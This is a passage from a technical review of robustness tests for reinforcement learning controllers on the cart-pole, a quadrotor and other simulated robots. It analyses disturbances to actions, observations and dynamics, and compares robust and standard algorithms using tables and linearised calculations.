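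The ranking also differs slightly between Glossop's August 2022 account and the later paper, although both describe the same kind of tests on the same four algorithms.

| Test | Glossop | Glossop and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White noise on the action | RARL has the highest score | RAP has the highest score |
| Step on the dynamics | PPO is ahead overall | RARL is marginally ahead |
| Impulse on the action | SAC and PPO handle more than RARL and RAP | SAC, PPO and RARL handle more than RAP |
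| The two robust algorithms overall | RAP is often less stable than RARL | RAP is the best robust approach |

Mislabeling might explain part of this. The earlier account's list of controllers uses "RARL" for both robust algorithms, so someone could easily have swapped the two in a plot. A swap would explain the first and last rows of the table but not the middle two. The group may also have retrained the agents between the two versions, and different random seeds can reverse a small lead.

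The disagreements mostly involve small margins, so the broader pattern holds. In both versions, PPO performs best under step disturbances to the action and the observation, and every agent fails under wave disturbances to the observation. But neither version gives good grounds for choosing between RAP and RARL.

### Three more algorithms on the cart-pole

For the supplement, Glossop and colleagues compared six agents by RMSE: PPO, RARL, RAP, WCPG, RAAC and PPO with domain randomisation. They first looked at how well each one learned. On the cart-pole, WCPG learned fastest. PPO with domain randomisation started slowly and erratically, probably because it had to explore many different cart-poles, but it settled down later. RAAC's error was still swinging widely when training ended, so its poor results in the later tests may reflect failed training more than a lack of robustness.

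They then varied one thing at a time: the length of the pole, the amount of uniform noise on the observations, or the size of the taps on the pole. PPO with domain randomisation performed best overall. It had been trained on many pole lengths, which would explain its robustness to changes in length. Its training included no taps, but in a separate table its RMSE under taps was 2.3, compared with 20.6 for ordinary PPO. So for this task, varying the physical parameters in training also gave some protection against a different kind of disturbance.

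WCPG also did well, although it was trained only on the nominal cart-pole. It did better than the adversarial methods under strong taps and small changes in pole length, and under observation noise it beat even PPO with domain randomisation. RAAC did so badly under observation noise that its curve did not fit on the plot with the others. It outperformed some of the other agents only when the pole's length was far from the default.

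RARL and RAP again performed much like PPO. RARL had a slight advantage under taps with a scale above 0.3, which Glossop and colleagues attribute to its training against external forces. They similarly claim that RAP's training gave it an advantage under action noise, but the cart-pole figure they cite plots only pole length, observation noise and tap force. A table elsewhere in the supplement does include action noise, but it gives the claim little support. With a standard deviation of 3 N, the best of four versions of RAP had an RMSE of 0.256, compared with 0.264 for PPO, and two of the other versions were clearly worse than PPO.

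### The drone that follows a circle

The quadrotor's task differs from the cart-pole's because it has to fly round a vertical circle with a radius of 0.5 m, so its target keeps moving. At every control step, the simulator gives the policy the drone's six state variables and the next point on the circle. Glossop and colleagues tested the agents with changes to the drone's mass, noise on the motor thrusts, and a random force on its centre of mass.

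Several of the cart-pole results did not carry over to the quadrotor. PPO with domain randomisation lost its clear advantage and did better than the others only when the drone was unusually light. In training, its error had levelled off above that of ordinary PPO. Glossop and colleagues suspect that it got stuck in a poor solution, and that the ranges of the random parameters are harder to tune on a more complex task. Because this policy had not learned to follow the circle in calm air, its results don't show how robust a well-tuned version would be, or that domain randomisation is useless for drones.

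The ranking of WCPG and RAAC reversed between the cart-pole and the quadrotor. On the quadrotor, RAAC outperformed WCPG under all three disturbances and was comparable to RARL and RAP, while WCPG trailed the other agents until the disturbances became large. Glossop and colleagues suggest that WCPG's assumption of normally distributed returns is too simple for the harder task. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and both algorithms had unstable training curves on the quadrotor. The reversal does show that the ranking of these two methods on the cart-pole is a poor guide to their ranking on even a fairly simple drone.

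The results for the two systems agreed most closely on the adversarial methods. As on the cart-pole, PPO, RARL and RAP performed similarly on the quadrotor, except that RAP did better than PPO under noise on the thrusts and RARL did better than PPO under external forces. Each robust algorithm thus outperformed PPO against the type of disturbance used in its training. The supplement suggests that training against a mixture of disturbances might give broader robustness, but the group did not try this.

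The quadrotor plots compare the agents under disturbances to actions and dynamics but not observations, so the study's finding about observation noise comes entirely from the cart-pole experiments.

### Two changes at once

Real faults can occur together, so Glossop and colleagues also ran tests with two changes at a time. On the cart-pole, they varied the pole's length and mass. PPO with domain randomisation was again the most robust, followed by WCPG. PPO, RARL and RAP had nearly the same pattern of errors.

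The pole's length mattered more than its mass for most of the agents. This is expected, because the pole's equation of motion contains its length but not its mass. The default pole also has only a tenth of the cart's mass, so doubling the pole's mass increases the total by less than 10%.

It is more surprising that short poles were easier than long ones, because a long pole falls more slowly. One possible explanation is that a policy tuned for the default pole doesn't damp the swings of a longer one enough. Suppose that near the upright position the policy makes the cart accelerate by $k\theta+c\,\dot\theta$, where $k$ and $c$ are constants. If we leave out the control of the cart's position, the pole's equation becomes

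$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,\ddot\theta+c\,\dot\theta+(k-g)\,\theta=0$$

This is the equation of a damped spring. How quickly the swings die out, relative to how fast the pole swings, depends on the damping ratio

$$\zeta=\frac{c}{2\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{3}\,l\,(k-g)}}$$

The pole returns to upright without overshooting if the damping ratio is 1 or more, and swings back and forth many times if it is near 0. The ratio is proportional to $1/\sqrt{l}$, so a pole four times as long has half the damping ratio under the same policy. A neural network is more complicated than this linear rule, but it has the same difficulty if its inputs don't reveal the pole's length.

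Most agents also had lower errors when the length and mass changed together than when only one changed. Glossop and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. It means that one cannot estimate the combined effect of two faults by adding up their separate effects.

In the quadrotor experiments, the group varied the drone's mass together with the noise on its thrusts. Lighter drones were harder to control, which makes sense because an error in thrust accelerates a lighter drone more. WCPG had higher errors than the other five agents, whose errors were roughly equal.

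Oddly, the agents did better with more action noise. This was clearest for WCPG with light drones, which it was already flying badly. Motor noise seems unlikely to help a drone follow a circle, so the scoring may be responsible. RMSE can favour early failures, and the noisier flights may have crashed before large errors built up. Plots of flight duration would show whether they did. Without them, the result is not evidence that robots benefit from noisy motors, but it is a reason to doubt the quadrotor errors at the extremes of the range.

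### What two simple systems can establish

Ordinary PPO balances the nominal cart-pole almost perfectly but fails under random taps with a force of up to about the pole's own weight. Near-perfect performance in a clean simulation therefore does not guarantee robustness, even on one of the easiest tasks in continuous control. The cart-pole tests also show that adversarial training does not always make a controller more robust than standard training does, but they cannot show how often it would help on other robots.

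The cart-pole and quadrotor are both unstable and have smooth equations of motion, and in both the policy gets a reading of every state variable. Neither involves feet that strike the ground or fingers that grip an object, where a small change in friction might matter much more than any disturbance in these tests. Glossop and colleagues acknowledge the need to test robots with more degrees of freedom, and they added the quadrotor partly for that reason. But they ran fewer tests on it than on the cart-pole, and none with step, impulse or wave disturbances.

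The choice of algorithms matters just as much, because the main comparison includes only two robust algorithms, RARL and RAP, and neither trains against false sensor readings. PPO matched or beat them under observation disturbances, but this is weak evidence about robust algorithms in general. An algorithm designed for sensor errors, such as ATLA, might have done much better. Glossop named ATLA as a candidate for future tests, but the three algorithms the group added in the supplement did not include it.

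The hand-chosen ranges make it harder to compare sites. Because the group extended each test until the agents failed, nearly every plot runs from success to failure, whether the disturbance is mild or severe, so slopes on different plots are not directly comparable. The comparison depends instead on the size of the disturbance at which the agents fail, and whether that size is likely on a real machine. An action step of 5 N is about half the combined weight of the cart and pole, so tolerating it suggests real robustness. A sensor error of a given size is harder to judge without knowing what sensors the robot would carry.

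### Earlier and later tests

Yuan and colleagues had run a smaller robustness test on the cart-pole in 2021, when they introduced safe-control-gym. They changed the pole's length and added white noise to the force on the cart. Domain randomisation made PPO more robust, and RAP performed well with noise on the force but less well with a changed pole length. The later results agree with these, but the same laboratory produced both with the same software, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

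Yuan and colleagues also tested two controllers that use a model of the physics. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical method that calculates its feedback rule from linearised equations. The other learns corrections to an inexact model and uses the corrected model to plan ahead. Changes in the pole's length appeared to affect both less than they affected the reinforcement learning agents, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar systems. They reported no comparable advantage under noise on the force. Glossop and colleagues did not test any model-based controllers, so their results can't show whether reinforcement learning is more or less fragile than classical control.

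The nearest thing to an independent check is a student project at Lund University. Javeed and López Jiménez (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CrazyFlie 2.X Quadrotor*, trained TD3 to make a small drone hover, then tested it in simulation under a constant wind. They concluded that the agent was inherently robust to wind, although it had trained without any. However, TD3 only chose where the drone should move next. A classical feedback controller set the motor speeds and corrected for much of the wind's effect, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the poor results for forces on the cart-pole.

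Their results also depended on the direction of the wind. The reward fell as vertical wind got stronger, but sideways wind seemed to raise it. They suggest the drone tilted and used the wind to reach its hovering point faster, which is a little puzzling because that point was directly above the start. They also tested a real drone by disturbing it by hand and watching it return to its position, but they did not measure the forces. They say their findings corroborate those of Glossop and colleagues, but this refers only to the effect of training with disturbances. They did not compare disturbances at the three sites or test a robust algorithm.

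*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) tests a new algorithm, SAC-RIS, on the quadrotor from safe-control-gym, with an adversary that can alter each motor command by up to half of the controller's own maximum. SAC-RIS stayed within its safety constraints throughout and still flew the quadrotor well without disturbances. This is a stronger result for a robust algorithm than any in the Glossop study. However, the adversary in the tests came from SAC-RIS's own training, so this is another case of a robust algorithm doing well against the kind of disturbance it was trained on.

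*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a 2022 study of PPO and SAC on the cart-pole, apparently the one by Glossop and colleagues, without repeating its experiments. It summarises the study as finding that noise on the dynamics and observations is much more harmful than noise on the actions. This oversimplifies the results for agents trained without noise. Glossop and colleagues found that white noise on the observations did little harm to these agents, which failed only when the observation error was sustained, such as a step or a wave.

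The Dynamic Systems Lab, which developed safe-control-gym, still presents the suite with the cart-pole and the two simpler quadrotors in its *L4DC’26 Tutorial on Bridging Control and Learning for Safe and Scalable Autonomy* (2026). The tutorial's programme includes a comparison of control and learning methods on six criteria, including robustness.

The order of the sites may also change from one system to another. Wizwand, a website that indexes benchmark results, lists the best average returns on safe-control-gym under each kind of uncertainty. On the cart-pole they are 102 for action, 93 for dynamics and 59 for observation, which is the order one would expect from the Glossop study. On the quadrotor they are 94 for action, 156 for dynamics and 164 for observation, so action disturbances appear the most harmful. These figures are weak evidence because they come from different algorithms,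 and the action disturbances on the quadrotor may simply have been larger. The Glossop study has no quadrotor results for observation disturbances to compare with them.

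## Which kind of disturbance does most harm, and why?

In their 2022 study, Glossop and colleagues found that the agents withstood action disturbances better than disturbances to observations and dynamics. The abstract's wording, "robustness is more prominent for action disturbances", is easy to misread out of context, because it could mean that action disturbances are the main danger. In their conclusion, they call the agents more susceptible to disturbances in the dynamics and observations, and recommend particular care at those two sites. A team that misread the abstract might work on better motors when the result suggests focusing on sensors and outside forces.

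Glossop drew the same conclusion in her earlier account, except that she found very brief sensor errors did little harm. But she tuned the range of each test by hand, and the ranges are in different units. Her illustrations use noise with a standard deviation of 4 N on the action, 0.15 on the observations and between 0.1 and 1 N on the pole. The cart-pole is simple enough to convert these disturbances into comparable terms, and converting them shows that part of the ranking comes from the units and from where the forces act.

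### A sensor error becomes a force error

The calculations in this section are our own and are not part of the study. They use the standard values in Imperial College London's *Why CartPole?*, an interactive version of OpenAI Gym's task: a cart of 1 kg and a pole of 0.1 kg with a half-length of 0.5 m. We ignore any limit on the motor's force, except where stated. When the pole is nearly upright, the equations of motion from Yuan and colleagues reduce to

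$$\ddot\theta\approx15.8\,\theta-1.46\,F,\qquad \ddot x\approx0.98\,F-0.72\,\theta$$

As before, we approximate the policy by a linear rule, written here as $F=Ks$. The vector $K$ holds the four constants, or gains, $k_x$, $k_v$, $k_\theta$ and $k_\omega$, which set how strongly the policy reacts to each reading.

An action error $w$ adds to this force, so the cart receives $Ks+w$. The controller can cancel the error by commanding $-w$, because the command and the error act on the cart in the same place. With a sensor error $e$, the policy computes its command from the wrong state:

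$$F=K(s+e)=Ks+Ke$$

The sensor error therefore has exactly the same effect as an action error of $Ke$ newtons, and its size depends on the policy's gains.

The gains can't be small, because the cart-pole is unstable. A pole with a small lean $\theta$ falls faster and faster unless the force on the cart exceeds $10.79\,\theta$, where 10.79 N is the combined weight of cart and pole. To bring the cart back to the centre as well, the rule must satisfy

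$$k_x>0,\qquad k_\theta>10.79+0.67\,k_x$$

An angle error of 0.15 rad therefore acts like a force error of more than 1.6 N under any linear rule that balances the pole. The same disturbance would appear at 0.15 on a plot of observation errors and above 1.6 on a plot of action errors.

For most controllers the conversion is much larger than this minimum. Take two examples, a slow controller whose deviations die away roughly as $e^{-2t}$ and a fast one whose deviations die away roughly as $e^{-4t}$, with $t$ in seconds. Their gains are

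| Controller | $k_x$ (N/m) | $k_v$ (N·s/m) | $k_\theta$ (N/rad) | $k_\omega$ (N·s/rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.1 | 2.2 | 27.9 | 7.0 |
| Fast | 17.8 | 17.8 | 88.3 | 22.8 |

Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in all four readings produces a force error with a standard deviation of 4.3 N for the slow controller and 14 N for the fast one. For the slow controller, Glossop's illustrated observation noise is therefore almost the same disturbance as her illustrated action noise of 4 N. The agents coped well with both kinds of white noise, so those tests don't suggest that agents are more vulnerable to observation disturbances than to action disturbances.

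We don't know the trained agents' gains, and a neural network's gains vary from state to state. But a tester could measure them by changing one reading slightly and recording the change in the command.

### A push on the pole requires a lean

Dynamics disturbances and action disturbances on the cart-pole are both forces, so here the units match. The difference lies in where the forces act.

A steady push on the cart does not require the pole to lean, because the controller can cancel it. If a steady horizontal force $w$ acts on the tip of the pole, however, the pole can stay at rest only by leaning into the push, so that gravity balances it:

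$$\tan\theta=\frac{2w}{m_p g}$$

For a push of 0.1 N, about the weight of a 10-gram object, the lean is 11.5°, just short of the 12° at which Gym's version of the task ends the episode. For 1 N, the largest of Glossop's illustrated values, the lean would be 64°. The controller could instead keep the pole upright by accelerating the cart for as long as the push lasts. Against 0.1 N this takes 2 m/s², which would carry a cart from the centre to the end of Gym's track, 2.4 m away, in about a second and a half.

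If the force acts on the pole's centre of mass instead of its tip, the tangent of the lean angle is half as large, and 0.1 N requires a lean of 5.8°. So the ranking depends on where the study's taps land, which is uncertain.

We can also compare how strongly the same force turns the pole. In the linearised equations, a force on the tip produces

$$\frac{2(m_c+m_p)}{m_p}-1=21$$

times the angular acceleration of the same force on the cart. At the centre of mass the factor is 10. These large factors come mostly from the light pole. If it weighed as much as the cart, the factor for the tip would be only 3.

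The factors help to explain one of the starkest contrasts in the supplement, where action noise of 3 N hardly affected PPO but random taps of up to 1 N made it fail. The taps have a standard deviation of 0.58 N. They affect the pole's rotation as much as action noise of about 5.8 N if they land on the centre of mass, or 12 N if they land on the tip, so they were two to four times as strong as the action noise PPO withstood. Tests with action noise of 6 N and 12 N would show whether this explains the whole contrast, but the supplement has no results above 3 N.

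The quadrotor is vulnerable to side winds in the same way. A hovering drone can resist a sideways force $w$ only by tilting until $\tan\theta=w/(mg)$, so the 27 g drone in the supplement must tilt about 21° in a steady side wind of 0.1 N. An equal error in thrust requires no tilt, since the motors can correct it directly.

### What remains after the conversion

The next table shows where the cart comes to rest under three steady disturbances, again without force limits.

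| Steady disturbance | Slow controller | Fast controller | Lower limit for any stable linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 N on the cart | 1.8 m off centre | 0.11 m | None |
| Angle sensor wrong by 0.15 rad | 3.8 m | 0.74 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.1 N on the tip of the pole | 5.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.14 m |

The 2 N push is numerically the largest disturbance but does the least harm, mostly because the disturbances differ in units and leverage. The last column also shows a difference between the sites that converting units and adjusting for leverage would not remove. A designer can make the effect of a steady push on the cart as small as desired by raising the gains. Higher gains reduce the effects of the other two disturbances only up to a point, because stability requires $k_\theta$ to rise along with $k_x$. They also turn sensor noise into larger random forces, as the increase from 4.3 N to 14 N shows.

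A controller with memory could do better. It could estimate the steady push on the cart from the acceleration that its commands don't explain, then cancel the push completely. It could also detect a constant error in the angle sensor, if that is the only fault, because a pole that stays still with no force on the cart must be upright. But it could not detect a constant error in the cart's measured position, because the equations of motion do not contain $x$, so it would balance the pole with the cart in the wrong place. Memory also could not remove the lean that a push on the pole requires.

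Glossop suggests adding state estimation, which combines successive readings, often with a model of the physics, to work out the true state. This should help most with noisy sensors and with errors that conflict with the physics. It would help less against a steady push on the pole, because the controller would still have to let the pole lean even if it knew the state accurately.

The linear model also fails to predict the exception in the ranking, which is that brief sensor errors did almost no harm "even at very high values". In the model, a huge false reading produces a huge force, but a real policy's command usually has a limit. Suppose the limit is 10 N, the size of the push in Gym's task, and the controller acts 50 times per second. A false reading that lasts for two steps can make the policy push with 10 N for 0.04 seconds, which changes the cart's speed by about 0.4 m/s. The action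 impulse of 110 N that Glossop illustrates enters after the policy has chosen its command, so the limit doesn't reduce it, and it changes the cart's speed by 4.3 m/s in the same time.

### Does inertia or exploration explain the rest?

Inertia is a plausible explanation. Random forces on the cart mostly cancel out, as the earlier comparison of disturbance shapes showed, while a steady push keeps adding speed.

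Inertia averages out white noise in the force, which explains why white noise did less harm than steps and waves. It doesn't explain why the controllers seem more robust to disturbances in actions than in observations, because sensor noise becomes noise in the force and inertia averages that out too. The study's results fit this account, since white noise did little harm in either actions or observations, while sustained disturbances in either caused failures.

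The other candidate is practice. PPO and SAC explore during training by choosing each action at random from a distribution around a preferred value:

$$a_t=\mu(s_t)+\sigma\,\xi_t$$

Here $\mu(s_t)$ is the preferred command, $\xi_t$ is a fresh random number with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ sets the spread. The cart would move the same way if the policy always commanded $\mu(s_t)$ and a faulty motor added the noise. The policy therefore trains with action noise from the start, even in a simulation with no injected faults, but it gets no comparable training with false readings or pushes on the pole.

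Mild action noise may add little to the noise such a policy was trained with. If $\sigma$ is 2 N, adding independent noise of 1 N raises the total only to 2.24 N. This could be why PPO's RMSE showed no meaningful change, at 0.215 without action noise and 0.197 with 1 N of it. Glossop and colleagues suggest from such results that PPO may have an "intrinsic robustness" to action disturbances, but they don't explain its source.

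However, practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Exploration noise averages zero, but PPO also withstood a constant push of about 5 N, which it had never met in training. SAC failed at smaller steps than PPO and scored worst with sawtooth waves on the action, even though its objective rewards varied actions and so should have given it the most practice. In the piano tasks of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, SAC kept a higher and steadier reward than PPO under Gaussian action noise. The two algorithms differ in so many ways that neither comparison isolates the effect of exploration.

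Three experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Slower noise.** A tester could keep the standard deviation of the action noise constant but hold each random value for 1, 5 or 25 control steps. If inertia protects the cart-pole, every controller should tolerate less noise as the holding time grows. This should include a classical controller such as LQR, which never explored.
- **Different amounts of exploration.** The same algorithm could train with several values of $\sigma$, and the tester could then run only the preferred commands $\mu(s)$ with added action noise. If practice matters, policies that explored more should tolerate more noise. The tester would also have to measure their gains, because more exploration might lead to a policy that simply reacts more strongly.
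- **Common units.** With measured gains, the tester could convert each sensor error into newtons and plot it on the same axis as the action errors. Any gap between the two curves would be a real difference between the sites.

LQR comes with safe-control-gym, so the first experiment would need little new code. The main cart-pole tests include no controller that learned without exploration. Yuan and colleagues included LQR in their 2021 robustness tests but did not disturb its sensors.

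In Glossop and colleagues' supplement, adding noise to both the observations and the actions raised PPO's RMSE about tenfold. Action noise of 3 N alone raised it by less than a quarter. The observation noise therefore probably caused most of the increase in the combined test, unless the action noise there was stronger than 3 N. The difference could still come from the size of the disturbance rather than its kind, because the policy turns observation noise into force noise, and a modest error in the angle may have produced a force error well above 3 N.

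### Running and piano-playing robots

Two later suites tested action and observation disturbances on more complicated robots. Gu and colleagues used HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, to test PPO in Robust-Gymnasium. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 either to the state the agent observed or to its actions. In one version they added the noise during both training and testing, and in the other only during testing.

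PPO's performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when it had trained without noise, and SAC's also fell. Gu and colleagues treat both sites as vulnerable but don't rank them, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the order found on the cart-pole. They do show that a small action disturbance can reduce performance on some robots.

The equal noise levels do not make action and observation noise comparable. HalfCheetah's commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.1 is a twentieth of the full range. In the observations, the same 0.1 applies to joint angles in radians, speeds in metres per second and angular velocities in radians per second. For a joint turning at 5 rad/s, this is an error of only 2%, but an error of 0.1 rad in the angle of a foot could affect how it lands.

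Gu and colleagues also disturbed the actions of Ant, the four-legged robot, once every 50 steps. PPO's reward fell further at each of three strengths, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The drop is surprising for such a rare and small disturbance. If each curve comes from a separate training run, chance differences between runs may explain some of it.

Xu and colleagues rank the disturbance sites, and their order contradicts the cart-pole ranking. They tested PPO on piano pieces for two and three robot hands, with each of the suite's six types of disturbance. Action disturbances and changes in the hands' initial position did the most harm, while changes in friction and gravity generally did less.

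One reason may be that an action in OmniPiano is a set of target positions for the joints, so an error in the command sends a finger directly to the wrong place. The cart-pole's action is a force, which has to act for some time before anything moves far. Suppose a joint in OmniPiano can turn through 90° and its command runs from −1 to 1. The highest level of action disturbance, a shift of 0.15, would then move the joint's target by almost 7°. This would move the tip of a 10 cm finger by about 12 mm, half the width of a white piano key. The errors also affect all the joints at once, and each fingertip's position depends on several joints.

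The policy observes the positions of its fingers, so it could in principle correct a constant shift, as it can on the cart-pole. But each note is due at a set time, and if a finger arrives late or hits the adjacent key, a later correction can't undo the error.

The levels chosen for each disturbance must also have influenced this ranking. At the highest level, the hands start up to 50 mm to one side, about two white keys, while gravity changes by 15%, so it isn't surprising that the offset did more harm. A wider range for friction or gravity might have changed the order.

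The choice of score also matters. Xu and colleagues rank the sites by reward, but in a separate test with four hands they also report F1, which combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed. Observation noise of 0.05 left the reward close to its value with clean sensors, but F1 fell from about 0.29 to 0.15.

The reward includes credit for moving fingertips close to the right keys, so a near miss can still earn some reward. A listener would probably notice the difference, even though the reward mostly didn't reflect it. Sensor errors may therefore do more harm in these tasks than the published ranking suggests. Ranking all six disturbances by F1 would show whether they do.

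Xu and colleagues also tested combinations, starting with observation noise and then adding disturbances to the reward, action, gravity and initial position in turn. PPO performed worse as they added more disturbances. Because the order was fixed, one cannot tell how much of the harm each disturbance caused.

### When action faults do most harm

Glossop and colleagues mention delay as an example of an action disturbance, but all their action tests added a force to the command. Such forces are among the easier actuator faults to correct. Other faults can have quite different effects, as the linear cart-pole shows.

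The first case is an added force that follows the worst possible pattern. The slow controller from the earlier example gives very different results for three forces of similar size:

| Action disturbance | Effect on the pole |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 4 N, 50 draws per second | A typical lean of about 3° |
| A constant push of 4 N | A lean of up to 11°, then back to upright |
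| A push of 4 N that reverses at the worst moments | A lean of up to 31° |

The worst pattern reverses only twice, at times that reinforce the pole's swing. An adversary that can see the state could learn to produce a similar pattern, and resonance in a real machine could produce one by chance. The 2022 study's good results for action disturbances come from noise, steps, impulses and waves, none of which responds to the pole's motion.

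A limited motor makes this worse. If the motor can push with at most 10 N and a steady fault uses up 8 N in one direction, only 2 N remains to catch a pole that falls the wrong way. By a linear estimate, the controller can then recover even a stationary pole only from leans of up to about 11°, compared with about 53° without the fault. If the fault exceeds 10 N and persists, no policy can balance the pole.

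Delay can topple the pole without adding any force. The slow controller becomes unstable when its commands reach the cart more than about 0.13 seconds late, and the fast one at about 0.07 seconds. At 50 commands per second, a delay of four steps (0.08 seconds) is enough to make the fast controller fail. The fast controller was 16 times better against a steady push, but it tolerates less delay because its strong reactions to old information make the pole swing further each time.

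For a policy without memory, a delay in the motor and an equal delay in the sensors have the same effect, because in both cases the force on the cart depends on an earlier state. Testing delay would therefore do little to show whether action or observation faults are worse, though delay might well be the most harmful fault.

A weak motor multiplies the command by a fraction instead of adding to it. This reduces all the policy's gains together, and if they become too small, the policy can no longer stabilise the pole. The slow controller fails when the motor delivers less than about 55% of the commanded force, and the fast one when it delivers less than about 33%. Below these thresholds, a tiny initial lean is enough to make the pole fall, without any other disturbance.

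When a motor fails completely, the result depends on whether the robot has other motors that can take over. The cart-pole has none, so a pole that starts at rest with a 1° lean reaches 12° in about 0.8 seconds, whatever the policy does. A four-legged robot with a malfunctioning leg, a danger Gu and colleagues mention, may be able to limp on with the other three. The planar quadrotor can't recover from losing one of its two pairs of motors. In the equations of Yuan and colleagues, its rotation depends on the difference between the two thrusts, so any thrust from the working pair makes it spin, and without thrust it falls.

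## Why do standard algorithms often match robust ones?

RARL and RAP train against adversaries, yet neither consistently beat PPO in the cart-pole and quadrotor tests. Glossop and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training against an adversary may prepare the controller only for the kind of disturbance that adversary produces. It is also hard to make the adversary strong enough for the controller to learn from without overwhelming it.

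Both algorithms were retrained on the cart-pole with adversaries at four scales to study the effect of adversary strength. The table gives each agent's RMSE, so lower is better.

| Agent and adversary scale | No disturbance | Action noise, 1 N | Action noise, 3 N | Taps up to 1 N | Taps up to 3 N | Parameters × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no adversary) | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.264 | 20.142 | 25.542 | 17.617 |
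| RARL 0.01 | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.337 | 16.479 | 27.377 | 17.861 |
| RARL 0.1 | 4.744 | 3.587 | 5.027 | 21.733 | 26.929 | 18.018 |
| RARL 0.5 | 2.978 | 2.107 | 2.279 | 8.075 | 11.461 | 5.787 |
| RARL 1.0 | 6.845 | 7.092 | 6.463 | 9.513 | 12.738 | 6.331 |
| RAP 0.01 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.798 | 16.386 | 25.134 | 16.870 |
| RAP 0.1 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 19.607 | 26.398 | 16.932 |
| RAP 0.5 | 0.244 | 0.478 | 1.582 | 19.754 | 28.189 | 17.555 |
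| RAP 1.0 | 0.226 | 0.231 | 0.269 | 19.461 | 27.024 | 17.415 |

Training against adversaries helped RAP very little, whatever their strength. The adversaries alter the command, so RAP should cope best with action noise. But with noise of 1 N, its RMSE was between 0.211 and 0.478, worse than PPO's 0.197. With taps on the pole, RAP failed about as badly as PPO.

RARL's results depended much more on strength. At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, its error was at most half of PPO's under taps and about a third of PPO's with changed parameters. But the same agents did badly with no disturbance. At 0.5, RARL's RMSE on the nominal cart-pole was 2.978, almost fourteen times PPO's.

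Even RARL's best error under taps is too large for a controller that reliably balances the pole. Suppose every run either went as well as PPO's undisturbed runs (0.215) or failed as badly as PPO's runs with taps of up to 1 N (20.142). RARL's average error of 8.075 with taps would then mean that it failed in about 39% of those runs, and its average of 2.978 without taps would mean that it failed in about 14%. The real errors probably don't fall into two such distinct groups, but RARL at this strength seems to have lost the ability to balance reliably without taps in exchange for occasional success with them.

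Some of the pattern may be due to chance. RARL did worse at a strength of 0.1 than at 0.01 or 0.5 in five of the six tests. There is no obvious reason for an intermediate strength to be the worst, but one bad training run would explain it. Glossop and colleagues don't report the spread of these results, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

### Caution without an adversary

WCPG and RAAC maximise CVaR instead of training against an adversary, so they have no adversary strength to set wrongly. A smaller CVaR fraction $\alpha$ should make them more cautious. Glossop and colleagues retrained both with four values of $\alpha$ and again measured RMSE.

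| Agent and $\alpha$ | No disturbance | Noise on observations and actions | Taps | Parameters × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.202 | 2.135 | 20.476 | 17.656 |
| WCPG 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.649 | 8.276 | 5.659 |
| WCPG 0.3 | 0.279 | 0.369 | 15.608 | 10.305 |
| WCPG 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.328 | 10.340 | 6.703 |
| WCPG 1.0 | 0.238 | 0.319 | 10.157 | 6.918 |
| RAAC 0.1 | 17.143 | 15.928 | 18.704 | 11.957 |
| RAAC 0.3 | 6.188 | 5.956 | 8.538 | 4.678 |
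| RAAC 0.5 | 12.352 | 11.645 | 13.766 | 7.030 |
| RAAC 1.0 | 21.721 | 22.757 | 22.350 | 11.311 |

WCPG beat PPO under every disturbance, and at $\alpha=0.5$ or 1.0 it gave up little nominal performance. At first sight this is a success for a robust algorithm. But $\alpha=1$ should mean no caution at all, because CVaR then equals the mean return, and WCPG did about as well there as at the other settings. It even had its lowest error under noise. (If the code follows the formula as printed, a little caution remains at $\alpha=1$, equivalent to ignoring roughly the best 16% of returns.)

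So caution about bad returns probably accounts for only a small part of WCPG's lead. The group built WCPG on SAC, which might explain the lead, but the supplement has no results for plain SAC. This explanation is doubtful too, because SAC was no better than PPO under forces on the pole in the main tests. Running plain SAC through the same four tests would settle the question.

RAAC did best at $\alpha=0.3$ in every test, but it never learned to balance even the undisturbed pole. Its RMSE of 4.678 with changed parameters is the lowest in that column but still poor for a controller, much like RARL's result under taps.

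### Five robots in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues compared robust and standard training on five RRLS robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, the humanoid and Walker). They built all the baselines on TD3, trained each for five million steps with ten seeds, and tested the policies on a grid over three uncertain masses or friction values. On their normalised scale, TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The ± values in the table are standard deviations over the seeds.

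| Method | Ant, worst | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, worst | Humanoid, worst | Walker, worst | Mean, worst case | Mean, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.34 | 0 ± 0.06 | 0 ± 0.21 | 0 ± 2.27 | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 0.27 | 1 ± 0.16 | 1 ± 0.65 | 1 ± 3.32 | 1 ± 0.63 | 1 | 1 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 1.07 ± 0.36 | 0.86 ± 0.82 | 0.04 ± 4.10 | 0.57 ± 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
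| RARL | 0.44 ± 0.30 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.44 ± 2.94 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.25 ± 0.10 | −0.10 ± 0.24 | −0.31 ± 0.40 | −2.22 ± 1.51 | −0.04 ± 0.01 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 beat TD3 in the worst case by about 5 to 19 standard errors on every robot except the humanoid, where the spread is too large to rank any of the methods with confidence. Averaged across the tasks, it also beat TD3 in the average case, so optimizing for the worst case did not reduce its ordinary performance.

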